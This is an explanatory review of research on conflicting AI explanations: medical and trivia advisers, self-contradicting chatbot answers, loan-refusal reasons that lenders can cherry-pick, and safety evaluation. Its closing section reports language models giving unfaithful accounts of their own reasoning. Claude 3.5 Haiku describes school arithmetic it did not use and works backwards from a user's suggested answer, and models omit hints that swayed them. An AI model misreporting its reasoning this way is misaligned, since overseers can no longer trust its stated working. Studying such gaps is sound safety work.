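Miller calls his alternative "evaluative AI". In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The tool highlights the three most likely diagnoses without choosing among them, and the doctor selects one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then ask for the evidence for and against melanoma.

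Miller thinks a recommendation encourages people to fixate on one option and look only for evidence that supports it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. On this account, opposing evidence is useful when it bears on an idea the person already has, which may not be the AI's.

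Miller recognises that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort. He therefore recommends the approach for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider. The vote at his talk is weak support for it, because people may not like what helps them. In an experiment Miller cites, designs that made people think before accepting a recommendation slightly reduced overreliance, but participants liked them least.

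Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal using weight of evidence, a measure of how far a piece of evidence raises or lowers the odds of a hypothesis. For evidence E and hypothesis H, the usual definition is

weight of evidence = log [ P(E given H) / P(E given not H) ]

Suppose 30 per cent of melanomas itch and 10 per cent of other lesions do. Itching then has a weight of log 3, which is positive, so it supports melanoma. If the percentages were swapped, the weight would be −log 3.

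Participants who used this approach made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who got a recommendation or only an explanation. Underreliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation. Unlike the hotel experiment's results, these are evidence that opposing information can improve decisions without a second model. But the approach also gave no recommendation, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as showing evidence on both sides.

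### Panels of AI advisers

When several models give advice, people can see both how many agree and why. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and ran a follow-up on human-like advisers with another 88. Each participant predicted one of three things: a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. They made their own prediction for each of 50 cases, then read the advice and made a final one.

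The advisers were decision trees from a Rashomon set, each right on 35 of the 50 cases. A language model turned each tree's SHAP attributions into a short written explanation. When two trees made opposite predictions, one tree's explanation served as the opposing explanation to the other's.

Three advisers produced more accurate final predictions than one for income (73.7 against 70.6 per cent) and for dating (medians of 68 and 64 per cent), but not significantly so for reoffending. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one in any task. The most relevant results concern the panels of three, where participants saw either a unanimous panel or one dissenter:

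| Task | Kept own right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / one dissenter | Switched to a right majority's answer: unanimous / one dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
| Dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

With one dissenter, participants resisted bad advice much better but also rejected much more good advice. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after divided advice. When they had initially disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy for income was lower with divided panels than with unanimous ones. For reoffending and dating, the difference was not significant.

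These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of dissent, because the researchers did not randomly choose which cases would divide the panel. Unlike in the car experiment, the advisers here were more often right when they all agreed, so following a unanimous panel more readily was partly sensible. The cases that divided the advisers may also have been harder for people. The size of the minority seems to matter too. In panels of five, participants became more accurate after reading the advice when one adviser dissented, but not significantly so when two did.

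Experts do not always handle disagreement between advisers well either. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced players in a trivia tournament. Each team gave its own answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, teams were right 42.8 per cent of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7 per cent afterwards. When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82 per cent of the time, but they switched only 45 per cent of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right.

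Disagreement was especially harmful when one AI repeated the team's own mistake. Teams then failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. The disagreement could give teams a reason not to question their own answer, although a dissent is meant to make people question the first model. The study was observational, so differences between questions or AI teammates may explain part of the pattern.

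When the AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1 to 75.0 per cent over the rounds. The rounds had different themes, so the improvement may not all be due to learning, but the players could see how often each AI was right and had a reason to remember it. The participants in the car experiment never found out whether the advice had been right, so they could not learn when to take a disagreement seriously.

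## Users of a chatbot whose explanation contradicts itself

Unlike the trivia players, who had two AI teammates to compare, people who ask a chatbot a question usually get a single response, but parts of that response can contradict each other. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how users react to such contradictions. They use "explanation" to mean the details a chatbot gives to support its answer. These details can help someone check the answer even if they aren't faithful to how the model arrived at it. Bove and colleagues would class this kind of contradiction as "competing" because parts of one explanation conflict.

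### Sixteen people thinking aloud

In June 2024, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. Participants thought aloud and could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they still agreed with it in 9 of those.

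Some participants noticed contradictions. According to one response, Paris had hosted the Games more times than Tokyo, but both cities had hosted twice. Another participant asked whether Tesla's first car came out before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer.

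Participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence changed more often, rising in 19 cases and falling in 8. The sample was too small to measure effects, and Kim and colleagues used the study to decide what to test in a larger experiment.

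### An experiment with a fictional chatbot

In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight two-choice questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional chatbot. The questions came from a set of 12 based on facts from two National Geographic Kids books. Fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered each of them correctly. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance.

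Participants saw one prepared response per question. Theta was right half the time, and its answer came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Participants gave their own answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and could write a follow-up question, but Theta never replied. They didn't find out which answers were right.

The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. They didn't plant any contradictions, but when they reread the explanations, they found some in 3 of the 12 for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers.

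One of the three explanations began, "Yes, more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil", but then put Brazil's population at over 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. According to another, skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the figures it gave were 64 per cent for skin and 83 per cent for lungs. The last described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas also lay eggs.

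### What the explanations did

| Measure | Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as Theta | Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Gave the same answer as Theta | Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | Right | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | Wrong | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
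| Wrote a follow-up question | Right | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Wrote a follow-up question | Wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

An explanation made participants more likely to follow Theta, whether Theta was right or wrong. When answers had no sources, an explanation raised participants' accuracy from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent if Theta was right and lowered it from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent if Theta was wrong. In both cases, it also made them more confident and much less likely to ask follow-up questions. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link.

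Contradictory explanations reduced overreliance. Participants followed wrong answers 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent when it contradicted itself, so their accuracy on those questions rose from 16.7 to 30.3 per cent. Participants were most confident and asked the fewest follow-up questions when explanations were consistent, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference from contradictory explanations on either measure.

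The contradiction seems mainly to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect. With no explanation, participants followed wrong answers about 73 per cent of the time, averaged over responses with and without sources. Kim and colleagues describe overreliance as lower with contradictory explanations than with none, but the gap is only about 3.5 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the justification 5.13 out of 7 when the explanation was contradictory, not far below the 5.59 for consistent explanations and well above the average of about 3.4 for wrong answers without an explanation.

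Even the difference between consistent and contradictory explanations is less certain than it looks, because the two kinds were used for different questions. People may have been less inclined to believe the wrong answer about Brazil than the other wrong answers. Some participants saw the same three wrong answers without an explanation, so the researchers could check this with their existing data, but they don't report the comparison.

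### Why a contradiction might inform a reader

A contradiction in a chatbot's response is easier to resolve than the disagreements between LIME and SHAP that the teachers faced. To resolve those, the teachers would have needed to know what the network had learned. The chatbot's statements about Brazil are about the world, so a reader who trusts the two population figures can divide one by the other to get the right answer, without knowing anything about explanation methods or baselines.

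A user has to notice the contradiction. Kim and colleagues expected most people to notice it because the responses were under 180 words and needed no specialist knowledge, but the results suggest that few did. Agreement would fall from 83.3 to 69.7 per cent if about one reader in six noticed the contradiction, all of them rejected the answer, and everyone else behaved as if the explanation were consistent.

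The participants' comments suggest a similar figure. Nineteen people wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because its responses were contradictory. If the researchers assigned questions at random, about 140 participants saw at least one of the three contradictory explanations, so roughly one in seven of them mentioned the problem. Others may have noticed it but not mentioned it, or followed Theta anyway. Participants pointed out an inconsistency in an explanation in only 1.5 per cent of a sample of 200 follow-up questions, but this is weak evidence of how many people noticed, because about 70 per cent of all follow-up questions were about responses with no explanation.

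As with the doctors' X-rays, a contradiction is a useful warning only if it is more common with wrong answers. Contradictions appeared in three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers and none of the 12 explanations of right ones, which is weak evidence that they are. With so few right answers, the true rate of contradictions among them could be as high as about one in five. One explanation of a right answer came close to contradicting itself. It supported the claim that our eyes have more than a million moving parts but included the caveat that the individual components may not be moving parts.

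The way the researchers produced the explanations may also have made contradictions more likely, because they asked ChatGPT to defend an answer that its own figures refuted. If a chatbot got an answer wrong because it had the wrong population figure, its explanation would fit the answer. Kim and colleagues report that simply asking the questions produced similar responses, but they don't say how often the wrong responses contained contradictions.

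No participant saw a right answer with an explanation that the researchers had classed as contradictory. Such an explanation would probably make people doubt right answers too, causing underreliance. This matters more when a chatbot is usually right. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and contradictions appear in 25% of its explanations for wrong answers and 5% of those for right ones. Then 25 wrong answers and 45 right ones would have contradictory explanations. A user who rejected all 70 would usually be making a mistake, but one who looked them up would find 25 errors, compared with about 7 in a random 70.

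Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This would help the many readers who miss them, but given these numbers, the highlighting should prompt users to check an answer rather than reject it.

### One chatbot arguing both sides

Kim and colleagues built on an earlier experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty online participants, 16 for each of five displays, each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection written to fool readers. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict, which was right for 78 per cent of claims, with an explanation. Others saw two arguments by ChatGPT, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. Both arguments came from the same model, whereas the readers of hotel reviews saw explanations from two models.

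| Display | Accuracy when ChatGPT's single verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict with one explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Seeing both sides raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on those it got right. These figures imply that people shown both sides were right about 69 per cent of the time overall, compared with the 74 per cent that Si and colleagues report for people shown one explanation. Showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only if the chatbot were wrong on more than 40 per cent of claims. The display with both sides left out ChatGPT's verdict, so the opposing argument may not account for the whole effect.

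Participants most often chose the side that seemed stronger, doing so in 41.8 per cent of the written reasons that Si and colleagues analysed. This could mislead them, because ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. For example, one claim ranked Joe Torre third among baseball managers for career wins. The argument in favour repeated this, and the argument against correctly put him fifth. Readers could see that the arguments conflicted, but each was consistent on its own, so they could not tell which ranking was right.

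In another 26.9 per cent of cases, both arguments supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes declared a claim true when asked to refute it. This agreement was useful to participants, who took it as a sign that there was no good case for the other side.

Contradictions within a single explanation helped too. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. Among people who saw one wrong explanation and still answered correctly, 40.7 per cent of the reasons they gave mentioned such a contradiction. However, that group had 16 people, so the figure represents only about ten judgements, and it excludes everyone who noticed a contradiction but still answered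 incorrectly.

### Checking an explanation against documents

An explanation can also conflict with the evidence it cites. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict, the system's stated certainty and two documents that participants could open on the same page. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the system's uncertainty, and a control group saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

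The users reported using the documents in 67.8 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64 per cent of them opened both documents for every claim. Those who trusted the system less used the documents more (a correlation of −0.29), and those who trusted it more used the explanations more (0.26). Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between people.

Warren and colleagues measured trust only after the task, so lower trust may have led people to check the documents, or the documents may have lowered their trust. Participants' comments support both accounts. One checked the system's claims because they didn't trust it, while another trusted it less when its decision contradicted the evidence. The analysis of trust may also contain an error. Warren and colleagues report that people who trusted the AI more followed it more often overall (a correlation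 of 0.425) but less often within each of the three groups. These results seem incompatible, because the groups differed so little in their trust and in how often they followed the AI.

The uncertainty explanations deliberately showed conflicts in the evidence. One explanation, for a claim about windmills, cited a sentence as contradicting the claim and then cited part of the same sentence as agreeing with it. One participant found some of these explanations "very contradictory and confused". People who saw uncertainty explanations followed wrong verdicts 32 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for those who saw explanations of the verdict and 36 per cent for the control group. These differences were not significant.

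*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, reprints this study and discusses its limits. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show the effect of either kind of explanation on its own, and easy access to evidence may have hidden differences between them. Sun also points out that participants used the documents to spot persuasive explanations that didn't match them.

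Explanations seem to have replaced some of the evidence, although Sun concludes that they generally complemented it. In the groups that saw explanations, 55 and 57 per cent of readers opened every document, compared with 83 per cent in the control group. Readers who skipped a document could not have noticed if an explanation contradicted it.

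## Loan applicants given one reason out of several possible ones

People who check an AI system's explanation against documents can see when the two conflict. A refused loan applicant usually gets a letter that lists a few reasons without mentioning that another method would have produced different ones. Because she doesn't know about the disagreement, it can't change how much she trusts the model, but the choice of method can still affect what she does before she applies again.

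### Two correct reasons for one refusal

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 700 − 2u − 20q

where u is the percentage of her credit card limit that the applicant is using, and q is the number of times she applied for credit in the past year. The lender approves anyone who scores 600 or more. An applicant with u = 60 and q = 4 scores 500, so the lender refuses her.

To name the main reason, the lender has to compare her with somebody. American guidance allows comparison with the average of all applicants or with applicants who only just passed, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the non-profit research group FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. Suppose the average applicant has u = 50 and q = 1, and a typical applicant who only just passed has u = 20 and q = 3.

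| Compared with | Points lost through card use | Points lost through applications | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (score 580) | 20 | 60 | Too many recent applications |
| An applicant who just passed (score 600) | 80 | 20 | Too much of the card limit in use |

SHAP would give either row, depending on the reference group, and a letter based on either one would describe the model correctly. If the letter cites her applications, she will probably stop applying and wait, but even when q has dropped to 0, her score is only 580 and the lender refuses her again. If the letter cites her card use, she can pay the card down to 10 per cent of its limit, which brings her score to 600 and gets her the loan.

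American notices can give up to four reasons, so a lender whose model has two features could list both. If the model has hundreds of features, the lender has to leave most of them out.

### How often tools name the same reasons

Blattner and colleagues tested explanation tools on real American credit records. They selected 3,000 people whom an XGBoost model would have refused a credit card because it estimated their risk of default at above 10 per cent. Five companies that sell such tools named the four features most responsible for each refusal, and the researchers added four open-source versions of LIME and SHAP. The tools explained the same models, which ranged from a logistic regression with relatively few features to an XGBoost model and a neural network with hundreds of features.

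The table shows how many of the four reasons two tools had in common, on average:

| Tools compared | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, related features grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two tools | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.31 |
| Two LIME tools | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Two SHAP tools | 2.40 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| Two SHAP tools that select only features raising the risk | 2.38 | 1.79 | 2.13 |

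Two lists of four features picked at random from 400 would share 0.04 features on average, so the tools agreed far more than chance would produce. But for the complex models, an applicant who could compare lists from two tools would usually find at most one shared reason. The averages imply that a SHAP tool and a LIME tool shared about 0.35 reasons on average for these models.

Some of the tools were worse than others. For each refused applicant, the researchers looked for the person most similar to her on the four named features and checked whether the model would approve that person. If it would, something other than the four features must have mattered. With the complex models, the similar person would be approved 4 per cent of the time for SHAP tools that select only features raising the risk, 28 per cent for LIME and 33 per cent for features picked at random. The figure was roughly 20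 per cent for two other SHAP tools, which ranked features by the size of their effect and ignored the sign, so they could list something that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her.

Even the four best tools disagreed on about 2.2 of the four reasons, although all used SHAP and the same rule for selecting features. One considered only continuous features whose effect always ran in one direction. The others may have differed in their reference groups or in how they approximated the Shapley values. So a lender that has settled on a good method can still choose which reasons to give an applicant.

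Real letters use broader terms than these tools, such as "mortgage delinquency" instead of separate entries for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping related features removes most of the disagreement between good tools. Their counts support this only for the coarsest grouping, which sorts every feature into four types of loan product. The best tools agreed on an average of 2.13 reasons with 56 groups and 2.25 with 14 groups, so they still disagreed on almost half.

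The figures for the coarsest grouping also contain an error. For the complex models, the average for all pairs would require SHAP and LIME tools to share more than four reasons out of four, which is impossible. A separate test supports the conclusion better. It found that features named by two good tools were much more strongly correlated than random pairs (45 against 17 on a scale that goes up to 100).

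The credit bureau that supplied the data had hidden some feature names from the companies, so the researchers could not trace the reasons to actual letters.

### When the model changes too

A lender also chooses which model to use. Even when the models perform about equally well, this choice may lead to "inconsistent and even contradicting explanations" in practice, as Brunet, Anderson and Zemel conclude in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022).

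In the credit study, the XGBoost model and the complex neural network were nearly equally accurate, scoring 0.871 and 0.860 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When explained with the same type of SHAP tool, they shared 30 per cent of their reasons, or 1.2 out of four. The two simpler models, which scored 0.820 and 0.802, shared only 7 per cent.

This is model disagreement, which raises a different problem from disagreement between methods. Once a lender has used one model to refuse an applicant, the reasons it would have given her using another model are irrelevant to her refusal letter. They become relevant if she applies to a second lender, because what she learned from the first refusal may not apply there. A lender still choosing between equally accurate models is also choosing, perhaps without knowing it, which reasons it will give the applicants it refuses.

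### Choosing the reason that suits the lender

The tools in the credit study were at least designed to find the main reasons. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, consider lenders that choose among correct explanations to serve their own interests. Such a lender can switch methods, change settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gets a convenient explanation. It can do this without writing anything false or building a model that makes explanation methods give wrong results.

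The main example is a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset, for whom different algorithms produced eight counterfactual explanations. According to one, the applicant would have got the loan if the entry for "bank account" had been 1 instead of 0. Another changed only "other investments", from 0 to 24. Four versions of a third algorithm changed between four and eight entries each.

Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can bring any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. In this example, that is true only because one algorithm changed all 14 entries at once, including the applicant's sex. Without that algorithm, four of the features would never have appeared. The example is more convincing about leaving features out, since seven of the eight explanations didn't mention sex. Leaving features out is also more useful to a lender with something to hide.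 DiCE, a popular counterfactual tool, even lets its user list the features that may appear, so a lender can leave sex off the list and no explanation will mention it.

A lender may have motives other than hiding discrimination for choosing one explanation over another. If following different counterfactual explanations would get the applicant loans at different interest rates, the lender could pick the one with the most profitable rate. It could also give groups it likes small, practical suggestions and tell others to double their income, which would be discriminatory even if the model's decisions were fair. Goethals and colleagues offer no evidence of how often lenders do any of this.

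Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make a more general argument in *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. As Goethals and colleagues summarise it, the argument starts from the claim that a complex model's decision generally has no single true internal reason. Each explanation method makes its own assumptions, so the results can differ and somebody has to choose between them. When data scientists debug their own company's model, the person choosing the explanation wants the same thing as the person reading it, and having several can help. But a bank that has refused a customer a loan may not want her to find evidence of discrimination. If the bank chooses the explanation, she can't rely on it to contest the decision.

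The argument is strong for an applicant who wants to contest her refusal, because a correct explanation that leaves out her sex gives her nothing to object to. It is weaker for an applicant who mainly wants a loan. In the worked example, paying the card down to 10 per cent gets her approved whatever the lender's motive for suggesting it. She can also test the advice by following it and reapplying, without knowing anything about the model.

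### Whether following the advice works

To test this, Blattner and colleagues asked companies to propose changes, preferably no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. They then reran the models with those changes.

| Model | Applicants approved after the changes | Average number of changes | Changes outside the range seen in real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 8 | 27% |
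| Simple neural network | 66% | 7 | 32% |
| XGBoost | 36% | 62 | 25% |
| Complex neural network | 27% | 137 | 43% |

The advice often worked for the logistic regression, at least on paper, but usually failed for the complex models, even when it called for far more changes than a person could make. The most successful tool for XGBoost got 98 per cent of applicants approved, but it required an average of 235 changes per applicant. The least successful tool suggested four changes and got 7 per cent approved.

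These figures are low partly because the sample included people whose predicted risk was so far above the limit that nobody would expect four changes to get them a loan. The advice may work much better for people near the limit. On the other hand, the test assumed that applicants could change one feature without affecting the others. The researchers give the example of someone who is advised to pay off a credit card and does so with a personal loan, which could cancel most of the benefit.

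The proposed changes also varied more between companies than the reasons for refusal did. For XGBoost, two companies' proposals for the same applicant had no feature in common in 88 per cent of cases. The proposals don't necessarily conflict, because there may be several ways to qualify for a loan, and an applicant needs only one that works. But the lender's choice of tool largely determines which way she hears about.

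She also cannot safely treat a reason for refusal as advice. For XGBoost, the reasons and the proposed changes had nothing in common for 37 per cent of applicants, even when the same company supplied both. The worked example shows how this can happen. Compared with the average applicant, she lost the most points for her recent applications, but no reduction in them would have been enough to get her approved.

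Showing the applicant several explanations would give the lender less choice over which reasons she sees. Goethals and colleagues mention this as a possible benefit of many explanations, even where interests conflict. But Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that a lender will eventually risk revealing the whole model if it keeps adding explanations or lets people explore the effect of particular changes.

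### How often an outsider could detect selective reporting

Advice that works can still hide another reason for the rejection. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tell the story of Alice, whose lender, Bob, says she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and gets the loan. Bob had also found that she would have got it the first time if she had been a man. He did not tell her, even though this explanation changed only one feature and he had said he preferred explanations that change as few as possible.

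Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the best one available under the provider's real rule for ranking them. If E(x) is the set of explanations that the provider's models and methods can produce for applicant x, and u scores them, then an explanation e is cherry-picked when

u(x, e′) > u(x, e) for some e′ in E(x)

or when a better-placed explanation has the same score under a fixed rule for breaking ties. The difficulty is that an auditor sees only the rule that the provider states, and the provider can choose that rule after looking at the results.

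One of their examples shows how little this takes. A woman of 30 with a temporary job earns €25,000 and doesn't get a loan. One counterfactual explanation raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender. Another raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. The one that changes her gender is better if the rule is to change as few features as possible. But the lender can say that it prefers the smallest overall distance, with income and age scaled to the range of the available explanations. The distances are then

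√(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for the explanation with the change of gender

√(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for the one without it

and the lender can report the explanation without gender as the closest. This result depends on the scaling. If we scale income over a range of €100,000 instead of €10,000, the distances become about 1.000 and 1.020, and the explanation with the change of gender wins again. An auditor who found nothing wrong with either scale would have no reason to object.

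The researchers then tried to catch a provider who secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. They used the Adult census dataset, a random forest and ten runs of DiCE for each person. The auditor had the provider's code, model and random seeds, and could reproduce all ten explanations. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's data, checking ten people was enough to expose the selection. When the provider claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, checking the first ten people revealed nothing because so many explanations tied. Among the first 100 people, eight explanations broke the stated rule.

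These are two examples, and Hinns and colleagues don't estimate an overall detection rate. But the eight cases in 100 suggest how large an audit must be. An auditor who checked ten of those 100 people at random would miss the selection about 42 per cent of the time. If violations are equally common elsewhere, she would need to check about 36 people for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

This is also close to the best case for an auditor. If she doesn't have the seeds, she might compare the average quality of the provider's explanations with that of her own runs, expecting a provider who avoids certain features to produce worse explanations. The researchers made this comparison 100 times, each over 500 people. In 25 of the comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones. DiCE stops at the first answer it finds,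 so removing some features from the search can lead it to a better answer by luck.

A group of applicants who pooled their letters would have even less information. Hinns and colleagues conclude that detection is infeasible under almost all realistic conditions when only the explanations are available. An exception would be a lender that claims to use a very simple model but sends letters that no such model could produce.

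However, an auditor with access to the model can uncover discrimination without proving cherry-picking. She can change the applicant's sex in the data and see whether the decision changes, which the applicant can't do.

### What the law asks of the lender

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Blattner and colleagues reported that, as of July 2023, the rules prescribed no method for finding the reasons, discouraged giving more than four, and didn't require the lender to say whether the applicant's figure was too high or too low. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* explains that a notice under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, must name a specific feature the lender considered but need not say how or why it counted against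 the applicant.

In its 2022 guidance on algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders to validate the accuracy of their method for finding reasons, but not how to do so. Under its director Rohit Chopra, the bureau also warned lenders not to use standard checklists to misrepresent the reason for a refusal, according to The Financial Brand's article *Banks*. The bureau can withdraw such guidance without changing the underlying duty to give reasons, so lenders should check whether the guidance still applies.

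In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, on automated credit assessments, that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court added that telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result could be a suitable explanation. This is a counterfactual explanation, but the lender may have many to choose from. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions, including those based on credit scores, and of the main elements of the decision.

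None of these rules covers what a lender should do when explanation methods disagree. Hinns and colleagues want regulators to agree on standard procedures for each sector, and Goethals and colleagues want lenders to at least disclose their method and settings. The American guidance on comparison groups comes closest, because it allows other methods if they produce "substantially similar results" to the ones it names. But the two comparisons it names can give different results, as they did for the applicant with the overused card, and the lender could have sent her either letter.

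## Safety evaluators comparing a language model's stated reasoning with its internals

Unlike a refused loan applicant, safety evaluators at an AI company can often look inside the model they are judging. When they decide whether a language model is safe to release, they may have two accounts of what it did. One is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The other comes from researchers who analyse its activations, the numbers the network computes between the prompt and the next word.

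A model produces its own chain of thought, whereas LIME and SHAP are analyses that people run on it. If the chain of thought conflicts with sound evidence from the model's internals, the evaluator learns that the model can misdescribe its own reasoning. She needs to know this before she relies on the chain of thought to reveal misbehaviour, so the disagreement may be more useful to her than either account alone.

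### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They trained a second network to approximate the model's activations using 30 million features. Here, a feature is a unit in the second network that often responds to one recognisable concept, not an input such as income. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the answer.

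When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel calculations. One gave a rough estimate, in which features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other gave the exact last digit, because features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

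When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools: it said it had added the ones, 6 and 9, to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Adding 6 and 9 resembles a step in the graph, but carrying the 1 does not. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do arithmetic by a different process. Its training did not require its explanations to match its calculations.

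The graph describes the replacement network, so the researchers also tested it by changing activations in the original model. In one test, the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959. It used the same last-digit feature to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is labeled correctly, though the graph may miss other parts of the calculation.

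A wrong account of a correct sum does no harm, but another example is more worrying. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. In the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. An evaluator who read only the working would have seen a calculation that confirmed the user's answer, and missed that the model had worked backwards from it.

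The researchers confirmed this by changing the answer the user suggested. The model's reasoning consistently ended at the number they supplied. When the problem instead needed the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it found 8 every time.

### How often models leave out what influenced them

Researchers can change a hint and watch the answer in many models because the test requires no access to activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

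Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29 per cent of those given with a hint. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases. The rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

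The results depend heavily on the scoring method, so these figures don't show that newer models are more honest. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggested an answer, two of the methods agreed little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.06).

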